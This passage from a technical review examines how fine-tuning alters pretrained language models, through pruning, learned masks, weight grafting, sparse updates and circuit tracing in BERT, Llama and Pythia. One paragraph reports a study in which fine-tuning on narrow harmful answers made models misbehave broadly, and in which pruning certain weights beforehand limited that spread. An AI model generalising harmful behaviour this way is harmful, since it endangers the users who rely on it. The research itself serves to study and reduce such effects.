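More recent work on BERT suggests why weight magnitude doesn't capture the effects of fine-tuning. In *Pay Attention to Small Weights*, Zhou, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BERT-base on CoLA and found that the largest gradients tended to fall on small weights. On SST-2, they compared updating only the small weights, only the large ones or a random selection of equal size. Updating the small weights worked best and updating the large ones worst. Their optimiser based on this idea averaged 85.7 over seven GLUE tasks, compared with 84.6 for ordinary fine-tuning of all weights.

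So the smallest weights, which magnitude pruning would discard first, seem to be especially useful for learning the task. Zhou and colleagues suggest that large weights store features from pretraining while small ones can adapt. They also prove, for a simplified two-layer network, that training only the smallest suitable unit can add a new feature without changing the old ones. Fine-tuning could therefore construct new features even in a network that barely seems to change. It is unclear whether this happens in BERT, since small weights can also learn to combine existing features in a new way.

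### Pruning newer language models before or after fine-tuning

Gordon and colleagues expected their results to hold for other pretrained language models, but weight size is a much less reliable guide to which weights can be removed in some of them. *Efficient Post-Training Pruning of Large Language Models with Statistical Correction* (2026) reports that removing the smaller half of the weights without retraining raises perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, from 5.12 to 14.90 for LLaMA-2 7B and from 6.14 to 310.68 for LLaMA-3 8B. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) explains that learning masks, as in movement pruning, finds better subnetworks, but retraining takes so much computation that researchers turned to scores that need only a small sample of text. One of these, Wanda, multiplies a weight's size by the size of its typical input. *GradPruner* (2026) still uses fine-tuning gradients,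 taking those from the first steps to choose whole layers to remove.

One-shot scores can miss which weights matter for a task. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training* (2026), masks made directly from Wanda scores never beat the original model by more than 2.4 points, while masks initialized from the same scores and then trained on the task gained up to 53.2 points. This is better evidence than the BERT comparison that training on the task adds information about which weights to keep.

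The order of pruning and further training seems to matter little in newer models too. In *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026) removed attention heads and MLP units from Llama 3 models either before or after training them to imitate a larger model. Pruning before training did better in 31 of 45 comparisons, but by only 0.9 points on average. *TELL-TALE* (2025) removed whole layers and also found that both orders worked. In one comparison, the full fine-tuned model scored 85.00 percent, a model that lost seven layers after fine-tuning scored 86.66, and one that was repeatedly pruned and fine-tuned scored 87.37.

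Salim and colleagues also ranked the surviving parts by the product of weight and gradient, before and after pruning. The two rankings correlated at 0.95 to 0.98 when they removed 10 percent of the parts, but only at 0.69 to 0.77 when they removed half. A part's importance therefore depends partly on which other parts have been removed, so neither pretraining nor fine-tuning can fully determine it.

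Pruning may remove skills learned in fine-tuning first. In the same study, Llama 3.1 8B's score for following instructions fell from 0.74 to 0.41 at 30 percent sparsity, while knowledge and reasoning declined more slowly. *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following* (2025) pruned the MLP units with the narrowest range of weights from a smaller Llama model. The version tuned to follow instructions lost 22.7 points on the same test and ended level with the similarly pruned base model, at 13.7 percent. The paper concludes that pruning had removed only what instruction tuning had added. That would fit the view that fine-tuning makes shallow changes on top of pretrained abilities, but any badly damaged model may score 13.7 percent.

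Pruning before fine-tuning can also change what a model learns without changing how well it does on the training task. Fine-tuning a language model on one narrow kind of harmful answer can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes removing a set of weights linked to this behaviour before fine-tuning. The pruned models learned the narrow behaviour as well as unpruned ones, but it spread less to other subjects. Existing weights apparently determined how the new behaviour generalised, which supports the idea that fine-tuning reuses them. The GLUE scores in the BERT experiments could not have shown such a difference, because GLUE's development examples closely resemble its training examples.

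## Fine-tuning by switching weights off or changing very few

Movement pruning chooses which weights to keep and also changes their values. In *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested the choice alone by freezing BERT-base's pretrained weights and learning only which ones to switch off. On eleven tasks, the results were within a point of ordinary fine-tuning.

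A mask can turn even an untrained network into a fairly good classifier, so concluding that BERT already contained the machinery for these tasks requires a comparison with random weights.

### Learning a mask over frozen weights

Zhao and colleagues trained the mask on the task's own loss, using a method much like the one Liu and colleagues later used for word prediction. Each weight has a score that starts at a random value, and the weight stays on if its score reaches a threshold. The straight-through estimator applies the gradient for the mask entry to the score.

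Suppose a unit has two frozen weights, 0.5 and −0.4, and both inputs are 1. The target output is 0.5, and the loss is half the squared error. The threshold is 0.010 and the learning rate is 0.1.

| | Weight 0.5 | Weight −0.4 | Unit's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores at the start | 0.030 | 0.020 | |
| Mask | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Gradient for the mask entry | −0.20 | +0.16 | |
| Scores after one step | 0.050 | 0.004 | |
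| New mask | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The initial error is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, and each mask gradient is this error times the weight times its input. After one step the output is correct, although neither weight has changed.

Zhao and colleagues masked the top ten layers and the small layer that passes the final CLS vector to the classifier. These masks had about 71 million entries, 5 percent of which started at zero. The classifier had fixed random weights and its own mask. The table gives averages over four runs. CoLA scores are correlations multiplied by 100, named-entity scores are F1, and the rest are accuracy in percent. RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but was pretrained for longer on more text. The SWAG task is to choose the sentence that plausibly continues a description.

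| Task | Training examples | BERT, fine-tuned | BERT, masked | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | RoBERTa, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2,500 | 69.2 | 69.5 | 78.2 | 69.2 |
| MRPC | 3,500 | 86.1 | 86.8 | 89.8 | 88.5 |
| CoLA | 8,500 | 59.6 | 59.5 | 62.1 | 60.3 |
| Named entities | 15,000 | 94.6 | 94.5 | 94.9 | 93.9 |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | 93.3 | 93.2 | 95.0 | 94.5 |
| QNLI | 108,000 | 91.0 | 91.3 | 92.9 | 92.4 |
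| SWAG | 113,000 | 80.9 | 80.3 | 83.4 | 82.1 |

On BERT, masking and fine-tuning never differed by more than 0.7 points. On RoBERTa, masking did worse on all eleven tasks, slightly on ten of them and by 9 points on RTE. Zhao and colleagues suggest that RTE's small size may explain the gap, but masked BERT lost nothing on the same data. Masked RoBERTa did no better on RTE than masked BERT, so masking apparently gained nothing from RoBERTa's better pretraining on that task. They used one setup for every model and task and expected it to be suboptimal for some. They did not test MNLI or QQP, the two largest GLUE tasks, where fine-tuning has the most data for learning something new.

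The masked and fine-tuned models also make similar errors. With either method, models trained on tweet sentiment beat the constant answer on film reviews by about 20 points, while models trained on film reviews did worse than the constant answer on tweets. On MRPC and SST-2, accuracy stayed high along the straight line between the fine-tuned weights and the masked ones. Juneja and colleagues had found that models often generalise differently when they are separated by a barrier, a stretch of this line where performance drops. The lack of a barrier here is therefore a hint that masking and fine-tuning reach the same kind of solution.

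Most of the useful deletions were in the upper layers. Masking only the top eight layers gave 86.1 percent on MRPC and 70.5 on RTE, as good as masking the top ten. Masking only the bottom four gave 79.1 and 60.6. CoLA benefited from masking more layers, with its score rising from 53.8 for the top four to 59.5 for the top ten.

### Deleting about one weight in a hundred

Radiya-Dixit and Wang (2020), in *How fine can fine-tuning be?*, began with nearly every weight switched on and switched weights off through training. They trained the classifier in the usual way, but that can't explain their results, because training the classifier alone on MRPC produced a model that labeled every pair a paraphrase.

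| Task | Fine-tuned | Mask only | Weights switched off | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.3 | 81.5 | 12.9% | 36,816 |
| QNLI | 91.6 | 89.8 | 10.3% | 9,822 |
| CoLA | 55.2 | 50.8 | 2.9% | 804 |
| STS-B | 88.5 | 88.2 | 2.2% | 540 |
| MRPC (F1) | 90.7 | 91.3 | 1.3% | 345 |
| RTE | 67.1 | 68.8 | 1.0% | 234 |

Radiya-Dixit and Wang say that simple tasks such as RTE need few weights switched off and complicated ones such as MNLI need many. The number of training steps is a more obvious explanation, since both tasks test entailment but the MNLI run had 157 times as many steps in which to switch weights off.

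They also argue that the masks remove important, large weights, but the deleted weights were about as large as a random sample would be. Their average magnitude was 0.032 to 0.038, which is far larger than the smallest weights in the network. But a normal distribution with the standard deviation that Gordon and colleagues reported for BERT, about 0.04, has an average magnitude of 0.032. Some of the weights may have been deleted at random. The method keeps each weight with a probability that starts at 0.993, so about 0.7 percent of the weights would be off before any training.

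Fine-tuning by switching weights off does not require removing one particular set of weights. In the matrix that Radiya-Dixit and Wang examined, masks for different tasks shared only a few more deletions than expected by chance. Zhao and colleagues also found that masks were dissimilar even for similar tasks, and that different random starts produced different masks that performed equally well.

### Does deletion only uncover what was there?

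The argument for reuse starts from the fact that every weight in the masked model is either zero or unchanged from pretraining. Since masking adds nothing, the argument goes, whatever solves the task must already have been in the pretrained network, and the mask only removed what interfered with it.

Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, showed that deleting weights can itself contribute a good deal to a network's performance, an effect they summarised as "masking is training". They were studying why lottery tickets work in small image networks, and found that the networks did worse when the pruned weights were frozen at their initial values instead of at zero. The pruned weights had mostly been moving towards zero during training, so setting them to zero completed a change that training had begun.

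If so, a mask should improve an untrained network. Zhou and colleagues trained a network, used the trained weights to choose a mask, and applied it to the original random weights. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, accuracy rose from 10 percent, the level of guessing, to nearly 40 percent. A mask that kept only weights that were large after training and had not changed sign reached 80 percent on MNIST and 24 percent on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Replacing each remaining weight with a constant of the same sign raised accuracy to up to 86 percent on MNIST and 41 percent on CIFAR-10.

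Searching for the mask directly works better still. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) describes a subnetwork of a large random network that matched a smaller, fully trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. As the random networks grew wider and deeper, their best subnetworks approached the accuracy of trained networks. In *Slot Machines* (2021), each connection could take one of two fixed random values, instead of one value or zero, and the resulting network reached 97.0 percent accuracy on MNIST.

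Choosing which random weights to keep can replace training them. Suppose four connections carry the same signal to a unit, with random weights 0.61, −0.24, 0.15 and −0.47. Keeping the first two gives a total weight of 0.37, while keeping the middle two gives −0.09. Four weights have 16 possible subsets and twenty have about a million, so with enough parallel connections, some subset comes close to almost any target value.

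The random network already contained the digit classifier, but only in the trivial sense that it also contained a vast number of other functions, and the labelled examples were needed to select this one. The same could be true of BERT. Its mask has 71 million entries, so training could build a new ability by choosing which weights to delete, without changing the values of the rest.

The random networks lack BERT's success with few examples. A masked BERT reached 69.5 percent on RTE with 2,500 training examples, whereas MNIST and ImageNet, used for the random networks, have far more. This suggests that BERT's weights themselves contribute to its success, but the architectures, tasks and search methods also differ.

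### The missing comparison

A proper test of whether masking relies on mechanisms stored in pretrained BERT would learn masks for the same task over the pretrained weights and over the same weights shuffled within each matrix. Each version would need its own tuned learning rate, starting sparsity and training length. It would also help to train the shuffled weights in the ordinary way. If masking the shuffled weights worked as well as training them, masking would be about as powerful as ordinary training in this architecture, and its success on pretrained BERT wouldn't be particular evidence of stored mechanisms. If masking worked only on the pretrained weights, their arrangement would be essential.

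Zhao and colleagues provide almost no evidence on this question, because only the classifier's weights are random in their experiments. In their most relevant result, starting with 95 percent of the weights switched off led to poor scores on four tasks. They attribute this to the loss of pretrained knowledge, but removing so many weights also makes the network a poor starting point for training.

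Radiya-Dixit and Wang tried masking shuffled weights. On MRPC, the F1 score fell from 91.3 to 81.2, exactly the score of a model that calls every pair a paraphrase. They conclude that good masks exist only for pretrained parameters, which is too strong a claim for the one result they give. Kovaleva and colleagues had trained all the weights of a randomly initialised BERT on MRPC, and it did no better than a constant answer, so deleting weights can't be expected to succeed there. MNLI and SST-2 would be better test cases, because a random BERT learns a good deal from the labels on those tasks.

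As with the other random-weight controls, even a well-run comparison would not show whether fine-tuning reuses what the model learned in pretraining or just benefits from a good starting point. Distinguishing the two requires examining the model's mechanisms, as circuit studies try to do.

### How far fine-tuning moves the weights

Ordinary fine-tuning changes BERT's weights only slightly. Radiya-Dixit and Wang treated each attention matrix as a vector and measured the angle between its pretrained and fine-tuned versions. The average angle ranged from about 0.2 degrees on RTE to 5 degrees on MNLI, while two unrelated random matrices are about 90 degrees apart. By a measure based on absolute differences, the fine-tuned weights were 0.1 to 3.3 from the pretrained ones, compared with about 41 for a random initialization.

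The small distance between the pretrained and fine-tuned weights mostly reflects how long training lasted, so it is weak evidence that fine-tuning reuses what the model already learned. Across the GLUE tasks, the distance grew roughly with the square root of the number of steps. Random steps would spread out at the same rate, so some of the movement may have nothing to do with the task.

More importantly, a short distance between weights doesn't imply a similar mechanism. Take a unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that switches on when their sum exceeds a threshold $b$:

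| Inputs | Sum | Output with $b = 0.9$ | Output with $b = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | off | off |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | on | off |
| 1, 1 | 2 | on | on |

Raising the threshold from 0.9 to 1.1 changes the unit from detecting whether either input is present to detecting whether both are. The parameters of the two versions, (1, 1, 0.9) and (1, 1, 1.1), are 5.4 degrees apart, about as far as MNLI training moves BERT's attention matrices. A small change is enough to alter the network's behaviour when a quantity lies near a threshold.

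Swapping two units in an MLP block, together with all their incoming and outgoing weights, may change thousands of them by a large amount, but the block still computes exactly the same function.

Deleting weights illustrates how little a model's performance depends on how far its weights move. If the deleted weights are of average size, switching off 1 percent of a matrix rotates it by about 6 degrees, and switching off 12.9 percent rotates it by about 21 degrees. On RTE, the mask therefore moved BERT's weights perhaps thirty times as far as fine-tuning did, but the scores were similar.

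When BERT was fine-tuned on MNLI, the value and output matrices of the attention heads changed considerably more than the query and key matrices. A comparison of attention maps can therefore miss the matrices that fine-tuning alters most. Radiya-Dixit and Wang also froze the top two layers, where Kovaleva and colleagues had seen the largest changes in attention. These layers didn't need to change, at least on MRPC. The average F1 score was 88.8 with them frozen and 89.4 with every layer free to change, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

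### Grafting a few fine-tuned weights

Most of the movement in fine-tuning may be unnecessary. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, tested this by copying a few fine-tuned weights into the pretrained model. With pretrained weights $\theta_{\text{pre}}$, fine-tuned weights $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ and a mask $\gamma$, the grafted model is

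$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = \gamma \odot \theta_{\text{ft}} + (1 - \gamma) \odot \theta_{\text{pre}}$$

A zero in this mask restores a weight to its pretrained value instead of deleting the weight. The researchers started from the weights that had changed most, then adjusted the mask for 100 steps to reduce the loss on the task. They tested RoBERTa-base on 13 tasks, copying at most 0.01 percent of the weights, or fewer than 8,500.

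When RoBERTa was fine-tuned on a few thousand examples per task, the grafted models kept at least 95 percent of the fine-tuned accuracy. They roughly matched the fine-tuned model on SST-2, with 92.4 percent against its 92.3, but scored lower on MNLI (78.0 against 81.8) and QNLI (84.7 against 88.0). Always giving the same answer scores 51 percent on QNLI, and the grafted model kept about 91 percent of the fine-tuned model's gain over that baseline.

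This fits the idea that fine-tuning adjusts a large existing system at a few points. The rest of the pretrained network was evidently necessary, because when the researchers set the other weights to zero, the model failed even with 90 percent of the weights left. (That failure is surprising, since BERT normally tolerates the loss of its smallest 10 percent. A likely reason is that these masks favoured weights that had moved, and so could discard large weights that had stayed still.)

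The 8,500 weights were selected by optimisation. When few weights were copied, this method did much better than picking the weights that fine-tuning had changed most. Optimising the selection is itself a form of learning from labels, and it raises the same difficulty as the masks over random networks. There are about $2^{125{,}000}$ ways to choose 8,500 weights out of 85 million, so the choice can carry a lot of information about the task. The graft shows that a small set of changes is sufficient, but not that ordinary fine-tuning had put the ability only in those weights.

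The optimiser also affects whether a small graft exists. Panigrahi and colleagues found such grafts after training with plain gradient descent. After training on a single task with AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimiser that BERT's developers used, they found none that worked well unless they had penalised changes to the weights. The fine-tuned models in most BERT experiments may therefore spread the same ability over many more weights.

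They then reset the selected weights to their pretrained values and trained only those weights. This raised accuracy on QNLI from 84.7 to 87.4 percent. But when they applied the QNLI models to SNLI, an entailment dataset the models had not been trained on, the original graft scored 80.1 percent and the retrained one 66.4, although the two differ only in the values of the same few thousand weights.

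When a model was trained on eight tasks together, the grafts for different tasks overlapped little. Grafts for similar tasks shared slightly more weights, and a graft for one task mainly helped that task and a few related ones. The benefit was not always mutual. Grafting MRPC's weights helped on QQP, but grafting QQP's weights did not help on MRPC, although both tasks are about paraphrase.

### Sparse updates in newer models

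In newer language models, some kinds of training leave most weights unchanged even when no mask is used. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* compared published models before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers or trains it on preferences between answers. Between 68.5 and 96.0 percent of the weights had not changed. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86 percent were unchanged after more than 8,000 training steps.

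Rounding accounts for part of this. The models store weights in a 16-bit format where numbers near 0.04 are about 0.00024 apart, so rounding can erase a smaller change. But supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, left only 6 to 15 percent of the weights unchanged in models stored the same way. The paper attributes the difference mainly to the training data, because reinforcement learning often uses text that the model produced itself, or text close to it, so the model needs less correction. BERT's fine-tuning is supervised, so the finding gives no reason to expect sparse updates there.

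The changed weights were spread over nearly all matrices, and the updates had over 99 percent of the maximum possible rank. A full-rank update affects the output for every possible input direction, and few changed weights are enough to produce one. For example, changing only the diagonal of a 768 × 768 matrix gives a full-rank update but alters just 768 of its 589,824 entries, or 0.13 percent.

Training only the weights that had changed, from the same starting point and on the same data, reproduced the fully trained model almost exactly. Average scores rose slightly, from 40.3 to 41.9 percent with one training method and from 69.8 to 72.2 percent with another. Training those weights is enough, but Adewuyi and colleagues' results with random masks suggest that training other sets of weights would also work.

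Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models*, found a case where the choice of weights did matter. They identified MLP units that respond mainly to one language, such as Welsh or Georgian, and trained only those units' weights on text in that language. This improved performance in the target languages more than training random units or the whole model, and left general abilities intact. They describe the result as injecting new language capabilities, but the chosen units already responded to the language, so the training could equally be strengthening existing ones. The updates are small only relative to the model. For Welsh, they cover 0.92 percent of Llama 3.1 8B, which is 74 million weights, compared with 85 million in all of BERT-base's heads and MLP blocks.

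In the latest experiment, Shi, Yang and colleagues (*Ranking and Partitioning of Attention Heads for Sparse and Continual Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train half of the attention heads in a language model and froze everything else. Unlike pruned heads, the frozen heads still contributed to the model's output. They ranked heads by the size of the loss gradient on each head's own weights, measured once before training. The table gives accuracy in percent for two sizes of Qwen3 on test questions like those used in training.

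| Model and task | Before training | Top half | Bottom half | Random half | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, mathematics | 26.6 | 36.7 | 30.9 | 38.6 | 35.3 |
| 1.7B, instructions | 41.7 | 57.3 | 47.0 | 51.6 | 54.6 |
| 1.7B, coding | 53.7 | 59.5 | 57.8 | 58.5 | 61.6 |
| 4B, mathematics | 42.4 | 56.9 | 50.8 | 53.3 | 58.2 |
| 4B, instructions | 50.5 | 60.7 | 52.5 | 56.3 | 59.2 |
| 4B, coding | 64.6 | 69.8 | 67.1 | 66.7 | 66.4 |

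The top half of the heads beat the bottom half every time and often matched training all the weights. On average, a random half gained about three-quarters as much as the top half, and the bottom half gained a little over two-fifths as much. The choice of heads matters, but many different sets can learn a fair part of each task.

For very small training steps, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient, so the top-ranked heads are those through which the loss can fall fastest at first. The ranking doesn't identify the heads that already do the relevant work, because a head that does its job perfectly may have almost no gradient. Shi and colleagues found similar rankings across mathematics, instructions and coding, which suggests that pretraining largely determines which heads are easy to train. The starting-point explanation would predict this, but heads that many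 tasks reuse could produce the same pattern.

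## Tracing circuits before and after fine-tuning

The BERT experiments measured which parts of the model a task doesn't need, how much fine-tuning changes attention and weights, and what a subnetwork can learn. None traced how pretrained BERT performs a step of a task and then checked whether the fine-tuned model performs it the same way. Kovaleva and colleagues came closest with their two word-matching heads, but they didn't report what those heads did before fine-tuning.

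Since 2023, researchers have compared circuits before and after fine-tuning in models that predict the next token. Fine-tuning often left the pretrained model's computation in place and strengthened or redirected it. The evidence for this is weaker on tasks that the pretrained model could hardly do, which are the tasks most like those in GLUE.

### Circuits and activation patching

A transformer can be drawn as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, or sometimes individual neurons within an MLP block. An edge runs from one node to a later node that takes its output as input. A circuit is a small part of this graph that carries out a particular task.

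*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes circuit analysis from two easier kinds of study. Researchers can train a classifier on a model's vectors to test whether the vectors encode a property, or intervene on a component to test whether it causes a behaviour. In circuit analysis, they try to find the algorithm that produces the behaviour from the input.

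Its main tool is activation patching, which copies a component's output from one run of the model into another. Subject–verb agreement gives a simple example, with invented numbers:

1. Run the model on "The key to the cabinet" and record how strongly it prefers "is" to "are". Suppose the log-odds are 3.
2. Run it on "The keys to the cabinet" and store the output of every head. The log-odds are now −3.
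3. Run the first sentence again, but replace one head's output at the last word with the stored one. Suppose the log-odds fall to 0.

The two sentences differ only in the number of the subject, so this head must carry information that depends on it. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, measure the effect as

$$\mathrm{Suff} = \frac{G_{\text{base}} - G_{\text{patched}}}{G_{\text{base}} - G_{\text{source}}} = \frac{3 - 0}{3 - (-3)} = 0.5$$

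where $G$ is the average log-odds over many sentence pairs. Patching this one head therefore has half the effect of changing the subject itself. To measure whether the head is necessary, they replace its output with its average over many sentences:

$$\mathrm{Nec} = \frac{G_{\text{base}} - G_{\text{average}}}{G_{\text{base}}}$$

If the log-odds fall from 3 to 1, necessity is 0.67. Replacing a head's output with an average usually disturbs later layers less than replacing it with zeros, as Michel and colleagues did, but other heads can still compensate. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that results can vary with the metric and the way the prompt is altered.

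### Entity tracking in four versions of Llama

Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, compared the language model Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions of it. Vicuna-7B was fine-tuned on user conversations, Goat-7B on arithmetic with LoRA, and FLoat-7B on the same arithmetic with all its weights trainable. Each model read a description of which objects were in each of seven boxes, then completed a sentence such as "Box F contains the". The two arithmetic models did this better than Llama-7B, although none of the fine-tuning was aimed at tracking boxes.

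The researchers searched for Llama's circuit backwards from the answer. They used path patching, which changes only what one component passes to another, and scored each path by

$$\frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{original}}}{p_{\text{original}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the correct object. Paths with the most negative scores matter most. This gave them the heads that act directly on the answer, then the heads that feed those, and so on. They dropped heads that added less than 1 percent to the circuit's performance, which reduced it from 90 heads to 72, out of 1,024 in the model.

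| Heads | Number | Position in the text | Apparent function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | 5 | earlier mention of the box label | gather information from that part of the text |
| Position detectors | 20 | box label in the question | find the position of the right object |
| Position transmitters | 7 | last word | pass the position on |
| Value fetchers | 40 | last word | attend to the object and copy it |

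(A head counts again if it works at a second position.) The search covered only attention heads and left every MLP block in place.

Prakash and colleagues tested what information the heads carry by using prompts for which each hypothesis predicts a different answer. Suppose the original prompt puts a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, and asks about Box X. A second prompt puts a book in Box A, a cup in Box B and a computer in Box C. The table shows the answer after patching heads from the second prompt into the first.

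| Second prompt asks about | Information the heads carry | Answer after patching |
|---|---|---|
| Box B | the object | cup |
| Box Y | the box label | pot |
| Box C, third in the list | the object's position | cross, third in the original list |

Since several heads may have to act together, the researchers trained a mask to select which ones to patch, then tested the selected heads on new examples. The detectors and transmitters mostly carried position, and the value fetchers carried the object. The same heads performed the same functions in the fine-tuned models.

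The next test replaced all heads outside a circuit with their average outputs and measured accuracy. Guessing among the seven objects scores 0.14, and random circuits the same size as Llama's scored almost zero.

| Model | Full model | Llama's circuit, 72 heads | Goat's circuit, 175 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
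| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Llama's 72 heads recover between 88 and 97 percent of each fine-tuned model's accuracy. This is good evidence that the old circuit still works after fine-tuning, but the circuit explains less of the improvement. Goat's gain over Llama is 16 points with all heads and 7 with only these.

A separate search in Goat found a circuit of 175 heads, which Prakash and colleagues describe as approximately containing Llama's. Their counts for the four groups add up to 54 shared heads, so Goat's circuit lacks a quarter of the 72 heads in Llama's. The difference in size is partly due to their choice of starting with 200 candidate heads in Goat and 90 in Llama, since path patching has no natural cut-off.

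Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning added components to the circuit. The last column of the table suggests that many of those heads were already useful. In Llama before fine-tuning, the 175 heads in Goat's circuit score 0.77, 11 points above the full model. Prakash and colleagues suspect that averaging the other heads removes some that work against the right answer. Fine-tuning might then have improved the task largely by changing the relative influence of existing heads. But they used the fine-tuned model to choose which heads to keep, so the same caution applies as with learned masks.

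### Patching between models

Prakash and colleagues ran Llama and Goat on the same prompt and copied the outputs of selected heads from Goat into Llama to locate the improvement. They did the same with FLoat. Patching the value fetchers alone raised Llama's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model. Patching the position transmitters also improved accuracy considerably.

It is surprising that this works, since fine-tuning could have changed how heads encode the information they pass on. Llama could evidently still use the fine-tuned heads' outputs.

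The value fetchers come last in the circuit, and their output already contains the chosen object. Copying that output from Goat into Llama could therefore have fixed Llama's answer even if Goat had found the right box by an entirely new method. The experiment shows where the improvement becomes visible, which may be later than where it arises. The result for the position transmitters is more informative, because Llama's own later heads still had to use the position to find the object.

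The circuit is also incomplete. When the researchers disabled all the value fetchers in the full Llama model, accuracy fell to 0.19, and the circuit alone scored zero without them. Heads outside the circuit must therefore contribute, perhaps as backups. The study's main limitation is its training data. Training on arithmetic problems is unlikely to produce a new mechanism for tracking boxes, so one would expect any improvement to come from an existing one.

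### Wrappers over surviving capabilities

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) avoided some of the guesswork by studying small transformers whose abilities they controlled. They built some with Tracr, which compiles a program into transformer weights, and trained others on strings from artificial grammars.

In the main experiment, a model learned in pretraining to count letters, mostly *a*. Fine-tuning then taught it to count *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could take a shortcut:

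$$\text{answer} = g(f(x)), \qquad f(x) = \text{number of } a\text{'s}, \qquad g(n) = n + 1$$

This correctly gives 3 for "ababb" but gives 4 instead of 1 for "aaab", which breaks the pattern. Jain and colleagues call $g$ a wrapper, a small addition that changes how the model uses an existing capability.

When counting *b* was very rare in pretraining, the fine-tuned models mostly succeeded only on strings that followed the pattern. Removing 5 to 15 neurons from such a model restored its ability to count *a* and damaged its performance on the new task. This is strong evidence for a wrapper, since the same small deletion affected both tasks in the predicted directions. Classifiers trained on the model's vectors could still recover the number of *a*'s.

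Further training on the original task, counting *a*, quickly restored the ability. This took 100 to 1,000 steps if the pretraining data had included enough examples of counting *b*, and about 3,000 if it had not. A comparison model that had learned to count *b* in pretraining needed 4,500 steps to learn to count *a*.

The researchers repeated the experiment with models trained to write children's stories, fine-tuning them to avoid plot twists. After one such procedure, 12 percent of the stories had a twist, the same share as for a model pretrained on data without twists. Thirty steps of training to write twists raised the share to 56 percent in the fine-tuned model and 31 percent in the model pretrained without them. Nearly all the reported shares are close to multiples of a sixteenth, so they may come from very small samples. However, the difference between the models is in the same direction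 for the other fine-tuning procedures.

Fast recovery shows that fine-tuning didn't erase the old capability, but not that the new task depends on it, because a model could keep counting *a* and develop a separate way to count *b*. Some models seem to have done something like this. Jain and colleagues infer that these models learned to count *b* properly during fine-tuning, because the models had low accuracy at first.

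Fine-tuning changed models more when the learning rate was higher and no shortcut was available. In the Tracr model, attention moved away from *a* only when both conditions held. If counting *b* had been rare in pretraining, models learned the new task properly only with the higher learning rate and data that sometimes broke the pattern.

This makes it hard to predict what would happen in BERT. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned at a tenth or a hundredth of the average pretraining rate. Devlin and colleagues reduced BERT's learning rate much less, from a peak of 0.0001 in pretraining to between 0.00002 and 0.00005 in fine-tuning. But GLUE has shortcuts, such as word overlap in MNLI, so a thin wrapper over word matching could score well without any new mechanism for inference.

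### Larger changes in connections

In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) objected that earlier studies had chosen tasks the pretrained model could already do. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on mathematical tasks where it started with low accuracy. Full fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 18.3 to 79.2 percent on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, and from 15.7 to 91.5 percent on continuing number sequences.

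They looked for circuits at successive points in training, using a method that estimates the effect of patching each edge:

$$\Delta L(E) \approx \left| (e_{\text{corrupted}} - e_{\text{clean}})^\top \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{e_k} L(x) \right|$$

Here $e$ is what passes along the edge, and the gradient of the loss $L$ is averaged over $m = 5$ points between the clean and corrupted values. This resembles the importance score of Michel and colleagues, but using several points makes the score less likely to miss an edge because the loss is flat at one of them. Wang and colleagues kept the top 5 percent of edges as the circuit. To measure how fast it changed, they counted the nodes that entered or left it from one checkpoint to the next, averaged these counts over training, and divided by the number of nodes in the first circuit. They did the same for edges, which changed at two to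 three times the rate of nodes. Most edge changes were in the middle layers, and the lowest layers changed little. The pattern was the same with LoRA, full fine-tuning and two other methods, and in models of 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters.

Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning forms a new circuit by reorganising connections. The comparison between changes in nodes and edges is weak evidence for this, because a node stays in the circuit as long as it keeps any edge. For example, if fine-tuning replaces five of a head's ten edges in the circuit, the head still counts as an unchanged node.

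The change rate also counts an edge twice if it drops out and returns. Some of this turnover could be noise, since Méloux and colleagues found that circuits vary a lot when researchers only resample the examples. Comparing the changes with those from repeated searches of one fixed model would help show how much of the turnover is noise.

Another problem is that the pretrained model usually got the answer wrong. Most of the starting circuits reproduced more than 80 percent of its behaviour by the paper's measure, but a circuit can accurately reproduce wrong answers without containing a mechanism for arithmetic. A change in the circuit therefore doesn't necessarily mean that one arithmetic mechanism replaced another.

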